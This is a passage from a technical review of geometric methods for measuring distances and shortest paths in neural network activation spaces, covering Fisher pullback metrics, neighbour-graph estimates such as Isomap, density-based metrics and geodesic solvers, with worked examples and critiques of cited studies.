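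At the final layer, the pullback has an explicit formula. Softmax turns the model's token scores into probabilities, so token y has probability proportional to exp(λᵀγ_y), where λ is the context vector and γ_y the token vector. The Fisher metric on λ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. A step in λ is long if it raises the scores of some likely tokens relative to others. A step that raises all token scores equally has zero length, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) uses this metric to trace paths through the final layer.

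### Directions that cost almost nothing

For the weekday task, Wurgaft and colleagues track eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. The eight must sum to 1, so only seven can vary independently, and the first term of G_F has rank at most 7. The activation space has 4,096 dimensions, so at any activation this term is zero along at least 4,089 independent directions. A step v along one of these directions has length √ε‖v‖, which comes entirely from the second term.

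Oozeer and colleagues point out that without the ε term the formula isn't a Riemannian metric, because some nonzero steps would have zero length. But εI is a multiple of the Euclidean metric, so in nearly all directions G_F reduces to the measure it was meant to replace. Stretching the activation space also changes this term, even when every output stays the same.

A shortest path can wander far from any activation the model normally produces, because moving in a null direction adds so little to the path's length. If ε = 0.000001, a null step of 1 unit adds 0.001 to the length under G_F. A detour of 100 units adds 0.1, so it shortens the path overall if it reduces the length contributed by changes in output by more than 0.1. G_F has no equivalent of the decoder's uncertainty term, which kept paths near the data. Oozeer and colleagues write in their glossary that moving off the activation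 manifold adds a lot of length under a pullback metric because the map compresses those directions. The formula implies the opposite, since moving in a compressed direction adds little length.

Wurgaft and colleagues avoid some of this in practice. They choose a path through the output distributions and search for activations that produce it, without computing J_F. They limit the search to 32 directions taken from a summary of the model's activations. This rules out most null directions, but the restriction comes from the data, not the metric.

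A direction is also null only with respect to the chosen list of answers. Moving probability from "banana" to "bonjour" leaves all eight weekday probabilities unchanged, because both words belong to the combined class. G_F also doesn't measure effects on later tokens unless F includes them. Tracking the whole vocabulary would help but wouldn't remove the problem, because the metric also shrinks when the model is confident. In an example from Park and colleagues, the model gives probability only to words such as "father" and "uncle". The covariance matrix then has no component in the direction from "father" to "mother", so their equation for a step towards female words has no solution. They add αI to the matrix, with α a small positive number, which moves the model towards less certain outputs until the matrix regains a component in that direction.

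### Inputs that a network treats as equal

Zero-length directions make paths harder to find, but they can also show which inputs a network maps to the same output. Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations*, leave out the ε term and study the degenerate metric that remains. They put two inputs in the same equivalence class if a path of zero length joins them. The output can't change along such a path, so every input in a class produces the same output.

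A simple example is a linear map from three inputs to two outputs, (x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, 3x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃). Adding (8, 1, −5) to the input changes the first output by 8 + 2 − 10 = 0 and the second by 24 + 1 − 25 = 0. All inputs on a line in that direction therefore give the same output and form an equivalence class, even though a single such step has a Euclidean length of 9.5. In a nonlinear network, these null directions vary from point to point, so the classes are generally curved. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) traces them by taking a small step in a null direction, recomputing the direction and repeating. A step in a non-null direction leads to another class.

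Two inputs can produce the same output without belonging to the same class. For example, x² equals 1 at both −1 and 1, but no path of constant output connects the two inputs. The theory assumes smooth layers, full-rank weight matrices and a single coordinate system for each layer. The smoothness assumption excludes networks that use ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

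*Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The algorithm works on embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. At each step it computes the pullback metric, finds the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, picks one at random and moves a short distance along it. The time needed to find the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions makes it about eight times longer. A thousand steps took 339 seconds on average for a small image classifier and nearly two hours for a sentence in BERT, an older language model.

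Turning the resulting embeddings back into text is also difficult, because most points in embedding space don't correspond to any word. Benfenati and colleagues used a language model to propose nearby words, put them into the sentence and ran the classifier again. Some predictions changed, even though the path was supposed to stay in one class, so each sentence produced this way needs to be checked with the classifier. But the probability of the original prediction fell less than when they deliberately followed non-null directions, so the method preserved some of the equivalence.

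Benfenati and colleagues also used the metric's eigenvalues to rank the words in a sentence by their effect on a hate-speech classifier. The rankings had an average cosine similarity of 0.707 with people's annotations, compared with 0.700 for an existing method called Relevancy. They say this proves that their method is more effective, but the difference of 0.007 is tiny compared with the standard deviation across sentences, which is about 0.3.

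### A path that misses the middle answer

The set of output distributions a path may use can matter more than the choice between the Fisher and Hellinger distances. For example, a path over the ordered answers Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday might run from p = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to q = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Someone who wants the path to follow the order of the days would expect Tuesday to become the most likely answer halfway.

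On the sphere, the endpoints are √p = (0.894, 0.316, 0.316) and √q = (0.316, 0.316, 0.894). The midpoint of the arc between them is their sum, rescaled to length 1. Squaring its coordinates gives the probabilities (0.44, 0.12, 0.44). Tuesday's probability has risen only from 0.1 to 0.12, and the rest is split equally between Monday and Wednesday.

The arc has length 0.84. A route through a confident Tuesday, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), is twice as long, at 1.68, because the three confident distributions are all equally far apart. The Fisher metric does not place Tuesday between the other two days, since relabelling the answers leaves every distance unchanged. Real outputs can carry some information about the order of the days, because a model that answers "Monday" may give Tuesday more of the remaining probability than Wednesday. But with endpoints of (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.15, 0.8), Tuesday's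 probability is only 0.19 at the midpoint.

Other standard ways of interpolating don't help much. Park and colleagues compare two of them at the final layer. Both are called geodesics in information geometry, although neither is a shortest path under a Riemannian metric. The e-geodesic is a straight line in the context vector λ. The distribution at its midpoint is the square root of the product of the two original distributions, rescaled, so it favours outputs that both contexts allow. The m-geodesic is a straight line in the average token vector and corresponds to mixing the two distributions. When Park and colleagues interpolated between "a black dog" and "a white dog" in a model that matches captions to images, the e-geodesic raised the probability of a picture of a black-and-white dog, while the m-geodesic kept pictures of black dogs and white dogs likely.

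| Path from p to q | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-geodesic midpoint | 0.425 | 0.150 | 0.425 |
| Fisher midpoint | 0.440 | 0.120 | 0.440 |
| m-geodesic midpoint | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.450 |

Wurgaft and colleagues get an ordered path because they restrict the distributions it can pass through. They average the model's ordinary outputs for each correct answer, fit a smooth curve through those averages in square-root coordinates, and define g on that curve. A path along this curve must pass through Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. Oozeer and colleagues write what looks like the same metric but measure Hellinger length without the restriction, so their version favours the direct arc whenever the network can produce the distributions along it.

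Both versions of the metric are legitimate. The unrestricted version finds the path with the smallest total change in output, while the restricted version finds a path through outputs that resemble the model's usual ones. Oozeer and colleagues also note that the researcher has to specify the order of the days before fitting the curve, so the order of the outputs is partly built into the method. It would be more informative to find that the activations producing those outputs form a curve like the one through the model's ordinary activations, because fitting the output curve doesn't guarantee that.

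### Stretching near decision boundaries

The same kind of metric can measure distances between inputs. A classifier's decision boundary separates inputs that receive different labels, and an output metric usually stretches distances there. Suppose a classifier turns a score z into the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) of one of two classes. A small change dz moves the output a distance of ½√(p(1 − p)) dz along the sphere. At the boundary, where p = 0.5, this is 0.25 dz, about five times as much as at p = 0.99. Some stretching is hard to avoid, because a good classifier's output has to change from one label to the other somewhere.

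A network's hidden layers might not stretch space in the same places, since the final layer could in principle do all the stretching. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, using the pullback of Euclidean distance between hidden activations. They measured √(det G), the factor by which the network enlarges a small area or volume of input space. For example, if a network stretches one direction by a factor of 2 and a perpendicular direction by a factor of 3, a small square grows sixfold in area.

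In small networks trained to separate points on either side of a wavy line in the plane, the magnification had no clear relation to the line before training and peaked near it by the end. A network trained on handwritten digits showed the same pattern along blends from a 7 to a 6, with low magnification at the real images and a peak near the middle, roughly where the label changed. A 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, also showed the pattern, and the contrast grew with depth. Magnification also rose around incorrect boundaries, but not between three correctly classified images from one class, so the effect follows the boundaries the network has learned, even where they are wrong.

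*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) illustrates the effect with input angles that form a circle. After training on a two-class task, the network stretches the circle around the points where the class changes, so a small change in angle there moves the network's internal state further than the same change elsewhere.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found the pattern in a network trained without labels by a method called Barlow Twins, but saw no clear pattern with SimCLR, another such method. They suspect this is because SimCLR rescales its activations, which may make Euclidean distance between them inappropriate. Another limitation is that most of their images were pixel-by-pixel blends, which are unlike real photographs. As a partial check, they compared ambiguous digits from a generative model with clean ones and found higher average magnification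 for the ambiguous digits.

High sensitivity near a boundary might help a network separate classes, but it could also make the output change too much when the input changes slightly. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues leave open whether magnification improves accuracy on new data. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues measured boundaries directly in input space, without a pullback metric. They concluded that the boundaries lie close to ordinary inputs within large subspaces. A network's training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than its architecture or accuracy did.

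### Counterfactual explanations

Nearby decision boundaries are a problem for counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. A useful explanation might show which parts of a face would have to look different. The usual method searches for the smallest change that produces the new label, but this often yields an adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference.

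Measuring the change with an ordinary classifier's features doesn't solve this. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, explain that such a metric inherits the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier's features can respond strongly to pixel patterns that people can't see, so an image with the right pattern can have nearly the same features as a real member of the new class. By this metric, a path to that image crosses from one class to the other, though the visible content may have barely changed. Using an image generator to keep every step realistic isn't enough, because a powerful generator can also produce realistic-looking adversarial images.

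One remedy is to use features from robust vision models, which resist adversarial changes and represent visible content more closely. The method adds up the pullback metrics from several hidden layers, dividing each by the number of activations in the layer so that large layers don't dominate. Pulling this sum back through the generator gives a metric on the generator's latent space. A path that is short under this metric should change the visible image gradually.

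A robust metric can't exclude adversarial examples by itself, because an image almost identical to the original is close to it under that metric even if the classifier being explained mislabels it. The search procedure also matters. Zaher and colleagues start with a path from the original to a real image of the target class and shorten it with both ends fixed. They then let the far end move towards the original while requiring that the classifier still assign it to the target class. Starting from a real image makes the search less likely to stop at an adversarial image near the original.

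Zaher and colleagues report better counterfactuals than earlier methods on three image datasets. However, they explain the decisions of an ordinary classifier using a metric that comes from separate, robust models. The resulting path can show a plausible change that alters the classifier's answer, but its distances describe how the robust models represent images. The classifier may have relied on patterns that the path was designed to avoid.

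## Distances estimated from where the data lie

An output-based metric does not ensure that a path stays near the activations a model normally produces. Other methods compute distance from the activations alone. Some link each activation to its neighbours and measure distance along these links. Others make distances longer where activations are rare.

### From neighbour to neighbour

The best-known neighbour method is Isomap, which dates from the late 1990s. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, apply it to the way language models represent emotions. It has three steps:

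1. Choose a number k and join each activation to its k nearest neighbours. Each edge gets the Euclidean distance between its ends as its length.
2. For any two activations, find the route through this graph with the smallest total length. That total is the estimated distance.
3. To draw a map, place the points in a flat space of few dimensions so that ordinary distances there match the estimated ones as closely as possible.

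The method relies on a curved manifold being nearly straight over short distances, which makes Euclidean distance accurate between neighbours. It estimates longer distances by adding up these short ones along paths in the graph.

Estimating distances with a k-nearest-neighbour graph fails when two points are close in space but far apart along the manifold. Suppose 23 activations lie on a hairpin. Eleven are on the lower arm, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and so on to (10, 0), eleven are on the upper arm, from (0, 2.5) to (10, 2.5), and one is at the bend, at (11, 1.25). With k = 2, the graph follows the hairpin, and the distance between the two tips is 10 + 1.6 + 1.6 + 10 = 23.2. With k = 3, each tip's third neighbour is the other tip, because the tips are 2.5 apart and the next point on the same arm is 3 away. This false edge cuts the distance between the tips to 2.5. It also shortens 66 of the 121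 distances between points on opposite arms. For example, the distance from (3, 0) to (3, 2.5) drops from 17.2 to 8.5.

With few points, the choice of k can determine the estimated distance without causing any obvious error. On the ideal weekday circle, k = 2 gives a distance of 2.60 from Monday to Thursday, close to the arc's 2.69. With k = 4, the route can skip a day, and the distance falls to 2.43. With k = 6, every day is a neighbour of every other, so the distance is the length of the chord, 1.95.

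Modell and colleagues use the smallest k that keeps the graph in one piece. They still warn that short-circuits can cause enormous errors, and that researchers often have to remove edges by hand. Removing the longest edges doesn't reliably work. Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024), in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, point out that false edges aren't always longer than good ones, and use the surrounding connections instead. For an edge between x and y, they take the other neighbours of x and the other neighbours of y, and find the cheapest way of matching one group to the other through the graph. If W is the average number of edges this takes, the edge's curvature is

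κ = 1 − W,

which lies between −2 and 1. In a well-connected patch the two groups overlap, so W is small. For the false edge in the hairpin, the other neighbours of each tip are three edges from those of the other tip, so κ = −2.

Genuine edges can also have very negative curvature, so Saidi and colleagues add a second check. They remove all the suspicious edges and measure how far apart each edge's ends are in the remaining graph. If the ends are still close, they put the edge back. *Sobolev–Ricci Curvature* (2026) confirms that pruning by length alone fails to separate false edges from genuine ones, but it also reports that Saidi and colleagues' curvature often misclassifies edges when used alone. Any such test needs plenty of points. On a ring of seven weekdays with k = 2, for example, every genuine edge has κ = −2, the same as the false edge in the hairpin.

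Averaging over many routes is another way to reduce the effect of false edges in the neighbour graph. Oozeer and colleagues describe a distance called PHATE, which spreads heat from each point through the graph and compares the resulting patterns. A single false edge can be enough to spoil a shortest path, but it should distort PHATE less. Neighbour graphs can also supply routes for steering, for example between two personas of a chatbot.

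### Making empty regions expensive

The second approach assigns a length to every small step, including steps between data points. The metric that Wurgaft and colleagues associate with steering along a curve is

G_E(h) = (αe^(−E(h)) + β)⁻¹ I,

where E is an energy function that is low for common activations and high for rare ones, and α and β are positive constants. The term e^(−E) acts as a density, up to a constant factor. Because the matrix is a multiple of the identity I, it stretches all directions at a point equally.

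The formula comes from *Follow the Energy, Find the Path* (Bethune, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2025), which sets α and β so that the multiplier is about 1 on the data and 1,000 in empty regions. A step in an empty region is then √1000 ≈ 31.6 times as long as one on the data. On the ideal weekday circle, a factor of 1.38 was enough to make the arc shorter than the chord, so 31.6 is more than enough if activations fill the circle.

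If the activations cluster around the seven days, the route around the circle may not be shorter than the straight chord. Suppose the metric lengthens distances everywhere except within a radius r of each day. The route from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday makes three hops of 0.87, each with a lengthened stretch of 0.87 − 2r. The chord has a single lengthened stretch of 1.95 − 2r. The three hops are shorter only if r is above about 0.17. With tighter clusters, the shortest path cuts through the middle of the circle, even though the metric was meant to keep it near the data. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this in their language-model experiments by steering along a smooth curve through the average activation for each answer, which crosses the gaps between clusters by construction.

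Bethune and colleagues got E from an energy-based model, a network trained to lower the energy of real data and raise the energy of its own samples. Besides the inverse-density metric above, they tested a simpler one, (αE + β)I. They compared both with two older metrics on images of rotated letters, where the right path between two poses is a smooth rotation. The energy-based paths kept the letter's identity, while the older metrics' paths sometimes drifted towards other letters.

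They also interpolated between photographs of cats and dogs in a 1,024-dimensional latent space. The score below compares the images along the paths with real photographs, and lower scores are better.

| Path | Score |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 42.5 |
| Locally adaptive metric (LAND) | 39.2 |
| Radial-basis metric | 38.0 |
| Spherical interpolation | 32.7 |
| Inverse density from an energy-based model | 16.5 |

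Spherical interpolation follows an arc around the origin and uses no data, yet it beat both older metrics. The energy-based model did much better, but Bethune and colleagues note that the score measures images one at a time and doesn't show whether the whole path is right.

The weaker of the older metrics, LAND, has the advantage of needing no trained network. Blanchard and Allassonnière (2026), in *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration*, give it as a diagonal matrix with entries

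1/Gᵢᵢ(z) = Σₖ exp(−‖z − zₖ‖²/2τₖ²)(zₖᵢ − zᵢ)² + λ,

where the zₖ are data points, τₖ sets how far each one's influence reaches, and λ is a small constant. Steps are short in directions where nearby data spread out. If the sum is 1 for the first coordinate and 0.01 for the second, and λ = 0.001, a step along the second is 9.5 times as long. But a diagonal matrix can only favour the coordinate axes. If the data run at 45° to two axes, both sums are equal, and a step across the data costs as much as a step along them.

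Kim, Puthawala and colleagues (2024), in *(Deep) Generative Geodesics*, take the density p(x) from any generative model that can compute it. They multiply the length of a step at x by

(p₀ + λ)/(p(x) + λ),

where p₀ is a reference density. As λ grows, the factor approaches 1 and the distance becomes Euclidean. Suppose p₀ = 1 and p is 1 on the data and 0 elsewhere. Then λ = 5 makes empty regions only 1.2 times as long, while λ = 0.05 makes them 21 times as long. On a filled weekday circle, the shortest path switches from chord to arc when λ falls below about 2.6, so a researcher can choose either answer by setting λ.

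To find paths, Kim and colleagues join nearby points in a graph and measure each edge with this metric. This can correct the hairpin example. With λ = 0.05, the false edge crosses mostly empty space and has a length of up to 52.5, so the route around the bend is shorter again. Kim and colleagues prove that the graph distances converge to the true ones for uniformly drawn points, and observed the same for non-uniform points. Their demonstrations use toy shapes and handwritten digits, so they provide little evidence about activation space.

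Density metrics also depend on how often each kind of example appears. When Bethune and colleagues trained on letters that were mostly near upright, their paths rotated fastest near upright, because ten degrees of rotation counted as a shorter distance where the dataset held more examples. In a language-model experiment, the researcher usually writes the prompts, and adding prompts about Tuesday can shorten distances around Tuesday without any change in the model. A simple control is to resample the prompts so that every value is equally common and see whether the distances change.

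High density is also a poor guide to what is typical in many dimensions. In a standard Gaussian cloud with 4,096 dimensions, nearly all samples lie about 64 units from the centre, but the density at the centre is e²⁰⁴⁸ times higher than at a typical sample. An inverse-density metric therefore makes paths through the centre short, even though almost no samples lie there. Researchers can detect this by comparing the energy along a path with the energy of held-out activations, if they treat unusually low energies as a warning as well as unusually high ones.

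### When distance along the data matches distance in meaning

A distance can follow the data perfectly and still have nothing to do with meaning. Modell and colleagues connect the two through the assumption described earlier, that nearby values a distance d apart have cosine similarity g(d²). Their theory also assumes that the values of a concept and the directions that represent them are in continuous one-to-one correspondence. A path of length L through the concept then has a counterpart in activation space of length

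√(−2g′(0)) · L.

The sum of small steps converges to this length. If we cut the path into n equal pieces, the error for each is at most a constant times (L/n)², so the total error is at most a constant times L²/n, which goes to zero as n grows. On the ideal weekday circle, cosine similarity is cos(2πd/7), so g(s) = cos(2π√s/7) and √(−2g′(0)) = 2π/7, which is the 0.90 per day given earlier.

The theorem assumes that the concept varies continuously, so it does not apply to a concept with only seven separate values, because no continuous path joins them. Gupta and colleagues found that the weekday ring, the best-known example, behaves like seven separate states, which puts it outside the theory. Years are a better candidate. Modell and colleagues measured each year's distance from 1900 along a neighbour graph of GPT-2's activations and compared the resulting order with the calendar. The rank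 correlation was 0.97 by one measure and over 0.99 by another, so the years lie along the curve in almost exactly the right order.

Order is a weaker property than distance, though. The distances fitted only on the logarithmic scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the gap between 1998 and 1999 is nearly six times the gap between 1900 and 1901. A model could plausibly represent time this way, but any smooth curve fits some distance perfectly, namely its own arc length, so the good fit is weak evidence by itself.

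The theory concerns only the part of an activation that represents one concept, rescaled to length 1, while a real activation mixes many concepts. Modell and colleagues isolated the years with a sparse autoencoder. For dates and colours, they kept only the first few principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. They found that simple distances usually fit only after such a reduction, and that the components they dropped often had clear structure of their own. The correlation of 0.97 for dates therefore applies to a chosen projection of the embeddings. They suggest that similarity in the model depends on more than the calendar. This seems likely, but it also means that distances in the full space need not match any concept a person would propose.

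### How much data an estimate needs

Even if the theory holds, the researcher has to estimate the manifold from a finite sample. A basic step is to estimate its tangent, the flat direction or plane that best matches it near a point. For a smooth manifold of intrinsic dimension d and n sampled points, the error shrinks roughly as

(log n / n)^(1/d).

The exponent comes from the spacing between points. Spreading n points over a d-dimensional region leaves gaps of about n^(−1/d), and the logarithm accounts for the largest gaps in a random sample. A curved manifold departs from its tangent by an amount proportional to the square of the distance from the point of tangency, so the error in the tangent's direction is proportional to the size of the gaps.

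The table ignores constants, which depend on the manifold's size and curvature.

| Intrinsic dimension d | Error with 1,000 points | Points needed for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 650 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 0.61 | 260 billion |

The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions of the surrounding space (4,096), which helps with curves such as the one formed by the years. But no realistic set of prompts would be enough for a concept with ten independent aspects.

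The rate also depends on the samples being independent, the noise being small, and the manifold having positive reach. Reach is the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has a unique nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1. A smooth hairpin with arms 2.5 apart has a reach of at most 1.25, because a point midway between the arms is equally close to both.

Activations from templated prompts fail the first condition. Oozeer and colleagues describe their data for each task, a few hundred facts with about 21 paraphrases each, as finite and clustered, and they don't claim that a true smooth manifold exists. With 300 facts there would be 6,300 activations, and the formula with d = 1 would give an error of 0.001. But if the curve of interest is the weekday ring, those activations sit around only seven answers, and with n = 7 the formula gives 0.28. More paraphrases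 improve the estimate of each day's average position but add no information about the curve between days.

The noise condition probably fails in the full activation space but may hold after reducing the number of dimensions. Saidi and colleagues require the noise to be less than a third of the manifold's smallest radius of curvature, or 0.33 for a circle of radius 1. Random noise of 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates moves a point by 0.01 × √4096 = 0.64. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, keeping 64 dimensions, as Wurgaft and colleagues do, reduces this to 0.08. Averaging over prompts reduces it further, but also removes the scatter that a researcher needs to judge whether the points lie on a curve.

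Positive reach is harder to check. A smooth curve that a researcher draws through seven averages has positive reach as long as it doesn't cross itself, but the model's states may not follow that curve. They could lie along a path that bends sharply between the averages, or there could be no states there.

### Artefacts and controls

Templated prompts also make it harder to choose k. If the 21 paraphrases of a fact are closer to one another than to any other fact, the 20 nearest neighbours of each are the other paraphrases, so the graph is disconnected for any k below 21. The smallest k that connects the graph may then be large enough to add false edges, so it is no longer a cautious choice. The obvious control is to repeat the analysis over a range of k, as *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (2026) does for sentence embeddings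 with k = 10, 15, 20 and 30. A sudden drop in a distance as k rises suggests a false edge. Stable distances are some evidence against false edges, but a distance can also be stable because a false edge was already present at the lowest k.

Another problem is that distances become more alike as dimensions are added. Independent noise of size σ in each of D coordinates adds about 2σ²D to the squared distance between any two points. For the ideal weekday circle in 4,096 dimensions, typical distances are:

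| Noise per coordinate | Same day, two prompts | One day apart | Three days apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| 0.05 | 4.53 | 4.61 | 4.93 |

In the last row, two prompts about Monday are almost as far apart as a prompt about Monday and one about Thursday. Which points are neighbours then depends on small chance differences. Every edge also has nearly the same length, so the length of the shortest path depends mostly on how many edges it has.

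A similar problem may affect Choi and Weber's emotion maps. They measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a simple classifier could tell their activations apart. In Gemma-2-9B the average accuracy was above 0.9, close to the maximum of 1, so most of the 20 emotions were about equally far apart. The participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the distances spread over, was about 17. It would be 19 if all 20 emotions were equidistant. Choi and Weber attribute most of this spread to noise and look for a few directions that stand out from it. They report that their main findings hold with cosine distance. Researchers can detect the problem by comparing the spread of the distances with that of distances between random points that have the same variance in every direction. If the two look alike, the neighbour graph contains little information.

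Reducing the data to a few principal components removes much of the noise, but it can also create curves. Suppose each item has a position t on a line from 0 to 1, and items at nearby positions have similar activations. The two leading components then tend to look like cos(πt) and cos(2πt), whatever the items are. Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. If the order is cyclic, the leading components are a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, and the plot is a circle. An arch or ring in such a plot may therefore mean only that neighbouring items have similar activations.

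This means the shape of the weekday ring alone is weak evidence that the model uses a circle to compute anything. The ring can still be real, and Wurgaft and colleagues cite work that traces it to the pattern of similarities between days in the training text.

The emotion maps are harder to interpret. Choi and Weber found a V-shaped layout, with neutral at the vertex and positive and negative emotions along the two arms. It resembles a layout from psychology, where strongly pleasant or unpleasant emotions also tend to be more arousing. They compared the layout with human ratings, then shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times to see how often as close a match arose by chance. The match was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral 7B's 32. This is good evidence that the models order emotions roughly from unpleasant to pleasant, but weaker evidence that they represent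 arousal, because the scaling method used to make the maps can also produce an arch from a single ordered quantity. Isomap straightened the layout towards a line, as it would if the V were such an arch.

Shuffling the labels can't distinguish between these explanations, because it destroys the order along with the arch. A better control is artificial data that keep the order and the similarity between neighbours but are otherwise random. If those data produce the same arch, the arch gives no information beyond the order. A more direct test for emotions is to compare ones that are about equally unpleasant, such as anger and sadness, and see whether the model's distances still follow differences in arousal.

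## How shortest paths are computed

A Riemannian metric gives the length of any path, but finding the shortest one in a space with 4,096 dimensions takes a numerical search. Hauberg warns that none of the many algorithms for this is fast and stable enough to be the gold standard.

### Moving points downhill

The simplest method represents the path as a chain of points z₀, z₁, …, z_K. The two ends stay fixed at the activations to be joined, and the points between them usually start evenly spaced on the straight line. If Δₖ = zₖ₊₁ − zₖ is the step from one point to the next, the path's energy is

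E = K Σₖ ΔₖᵀG(zₖ)Δₖ.

Each term is the squared length of one step. The algorithm computes the gradient of E, which is the rate at which E changes as each interior point moves, then shifts the points a little in the direction that lowers E, repeating until E stops falling. A faster variant, L-BFGS, uses the last several gradients to estimate how the gradient is changing, which lets it move the points farther each time. Oozeer and colleagues used K = 50 in Llama's activation space, so their search adjusted 49 interior points with 4,096 coordinates each, or about 200,000 numbers at once.

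Minimising energy also minimises length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, L² ≤ E, with equality only when all the steps have the same length. The lowest possible energy is therefore the square of the shortest length, and the path that reaches it has evenly spaced points.

Minimising length directly causes problems because length doesn't penalise uneven spacing. Suppose the decoder is again f(z) = (z, z²), with ends at 0 and 1 and a single interior point z, and each step is measured by the straight-line distance between its decoded ends. At z = 0.5 the length is 1.460. Moving z to 1 reduces it to 1.414, the length of the straight chord, because the path is then a single long step and the calculation ignores the curve between the ends. Minimising the energy avoids this problem. The energy is 2.25 at z = 0.5 and 4 at z = 1, and its minimum is at z ≈ 0.63, close to the true midpoint of 0.61.

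Oozeer and colleagues still minimise length. They cap the size of the gradient to prevent what they call path collapse, but this only slows the points down and does not change where the minimum is.

### Avoiding the full matrix

For a language model, G(z) is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with almost 17 million entries, and the search needs one at every point. But a pullback metric with the usual small extra term is G = JᵀJ + εI, so the squared length of a step is

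ΔᵀGΔ = ‖JΔ‖² + ε‖Δ‖².

The right-hand side needs only J. For the weekday task, J has eight rows, one per tracked probability, and about 33,000 entries. At four bytes per entry, storing J at 50 points takes 6.6 megabytes, while storing G would take 3.4 gigabytes.

Oozeer and colleagues computed J one row at a time, by differentiating each of the eight outputs through the three transformer blocks above the chosen layer. With 50 points, this takes 400 backward passes per iteration, or 80,000 if the search runs for all 200 iterations.

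### Holding the metric fixed

Moving an interior point zⱼ changes the energy in two ways. It alters the steps on either side, and it alters the metric that measures the step Δⱼ. For coordinate i of zⱼ, the gradient is

K [ 2(G(zⱼ₋₁)Δⱼ₋₁ − G(zⱼ)Δⱼ)ᵢ + Δⱼᵀ(∂G/∂zᵢ)Δⱼ ].

A common shortcut treats G as constant when computing the gradient, then recomputes it at the new points. This removes the last term, which is awkward to compute because G already consists of derivatives. Oozeer and colleagues call this shortcut the standard choice.

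The missing term is the part of the gradient that moves a point towards places where the same step would be shorter. Without it, some searches cannot find the shortest path. The density metrics in the previous section have the form g(z)I, where g(z) is a number. If the path starts as a straight line, all the steps point the same way, so the remaining gradient 2K(g(zⱼ₋₁)Δⱼ₋₁ − g(zⱼ)Δⱼ) points along the line too. The search can then slide points along the line but never move them off it. On the weekday circle, the search would return the chord from Monday to Thursday however much the metric lengthened paths through the interior. With the full gradient, and a metric that rises smoothly towards the centre, the points would move outwards towards Tuesday and Wednesday.

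The shortcut does less damage to pullback metrics, which can stretch different directions by different amounts. On the saddle from earlier, the remaining terms do push the middle of the straight path towards (0, 0), as they should. But the search generally settles in the wrong place. Hauberg derives the condition that a true geodesic z(t) satisfies,

d/dt (2Gż)ᵢ = żᵀ(∂G/∂zᵢ)ż,

and the shortcut in effect replaces the right-hand side with zero. It can also stop the search early, because L-BFGS checks whether each move shortens the path by about as much as the gradient predicts, and a gradient with a missing term predicts badly.

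This affects one of Oozeer and colleagues' results. They computed weekday paths with the exact output-based metric and with a small encoder trained to approximate it. The two sets of paths differed by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints, which they take as evidence that the encoder reproduces the exact metric. But both searches used the shortcut and started from the same straight line, so the paths would also agree if neither had moved far from that line. The ε term makes this more likely because it favours straight paths. With their ε of 0.001, this term alone would give a straight line of 20 units a length of 0.63, while the arc between two output distributions is never longer than 1.57. Comparing the paths with the straight line in all 4,096 dimensions would show how far they had moved, and Oozeer and colleagues list this as a follow-up.

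For pullback metrics there is a way to keep the full gradient without second derivatives. Hauberg suggests measuring each step by the change in the map's output, as in the example with one interior point, so that the energy becomes

E = K Σₖ ‖f(zₖ₊₁) − f(zₖ)‖².

Differentiating this automatically accounts for the changing metric. In a language model, f would give the square roots of the output probabilities, and each iteration would need roughly one backward pass per point, whereas computing J needs eight. The main risk is that the formula would miss a change in the output that reverses within a single step.

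### Solving the geodesic equation

Hauberg's condition is a differential equation, so a researcher can also solve it directly. A starting point and an initial velocity determine a unique geodesic. To connect two activations, the solver starts from one with a trial velocity, computes the resulting path, measures how far it ends from the other activation and adjusts the velocity.

This method, called shooting, is slow and often unstable. The equation involves every partial derivative of G. For a general metric in 4,096 dimensions, that means 4,096³, or about 69 billion, numbers at each point, although a carefully written program can avoid storing them. Correcting the aim requires differentiating the whole solution, which often magnifies small errors. Hauberg rarely recommends shooting for joining two points. It makes more sense when there is no second point. For example, Blanchard and Allassonnière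 used a form of it to extrapolate from a single image, such as to predict how a plant would grow.

### Curves from a small network

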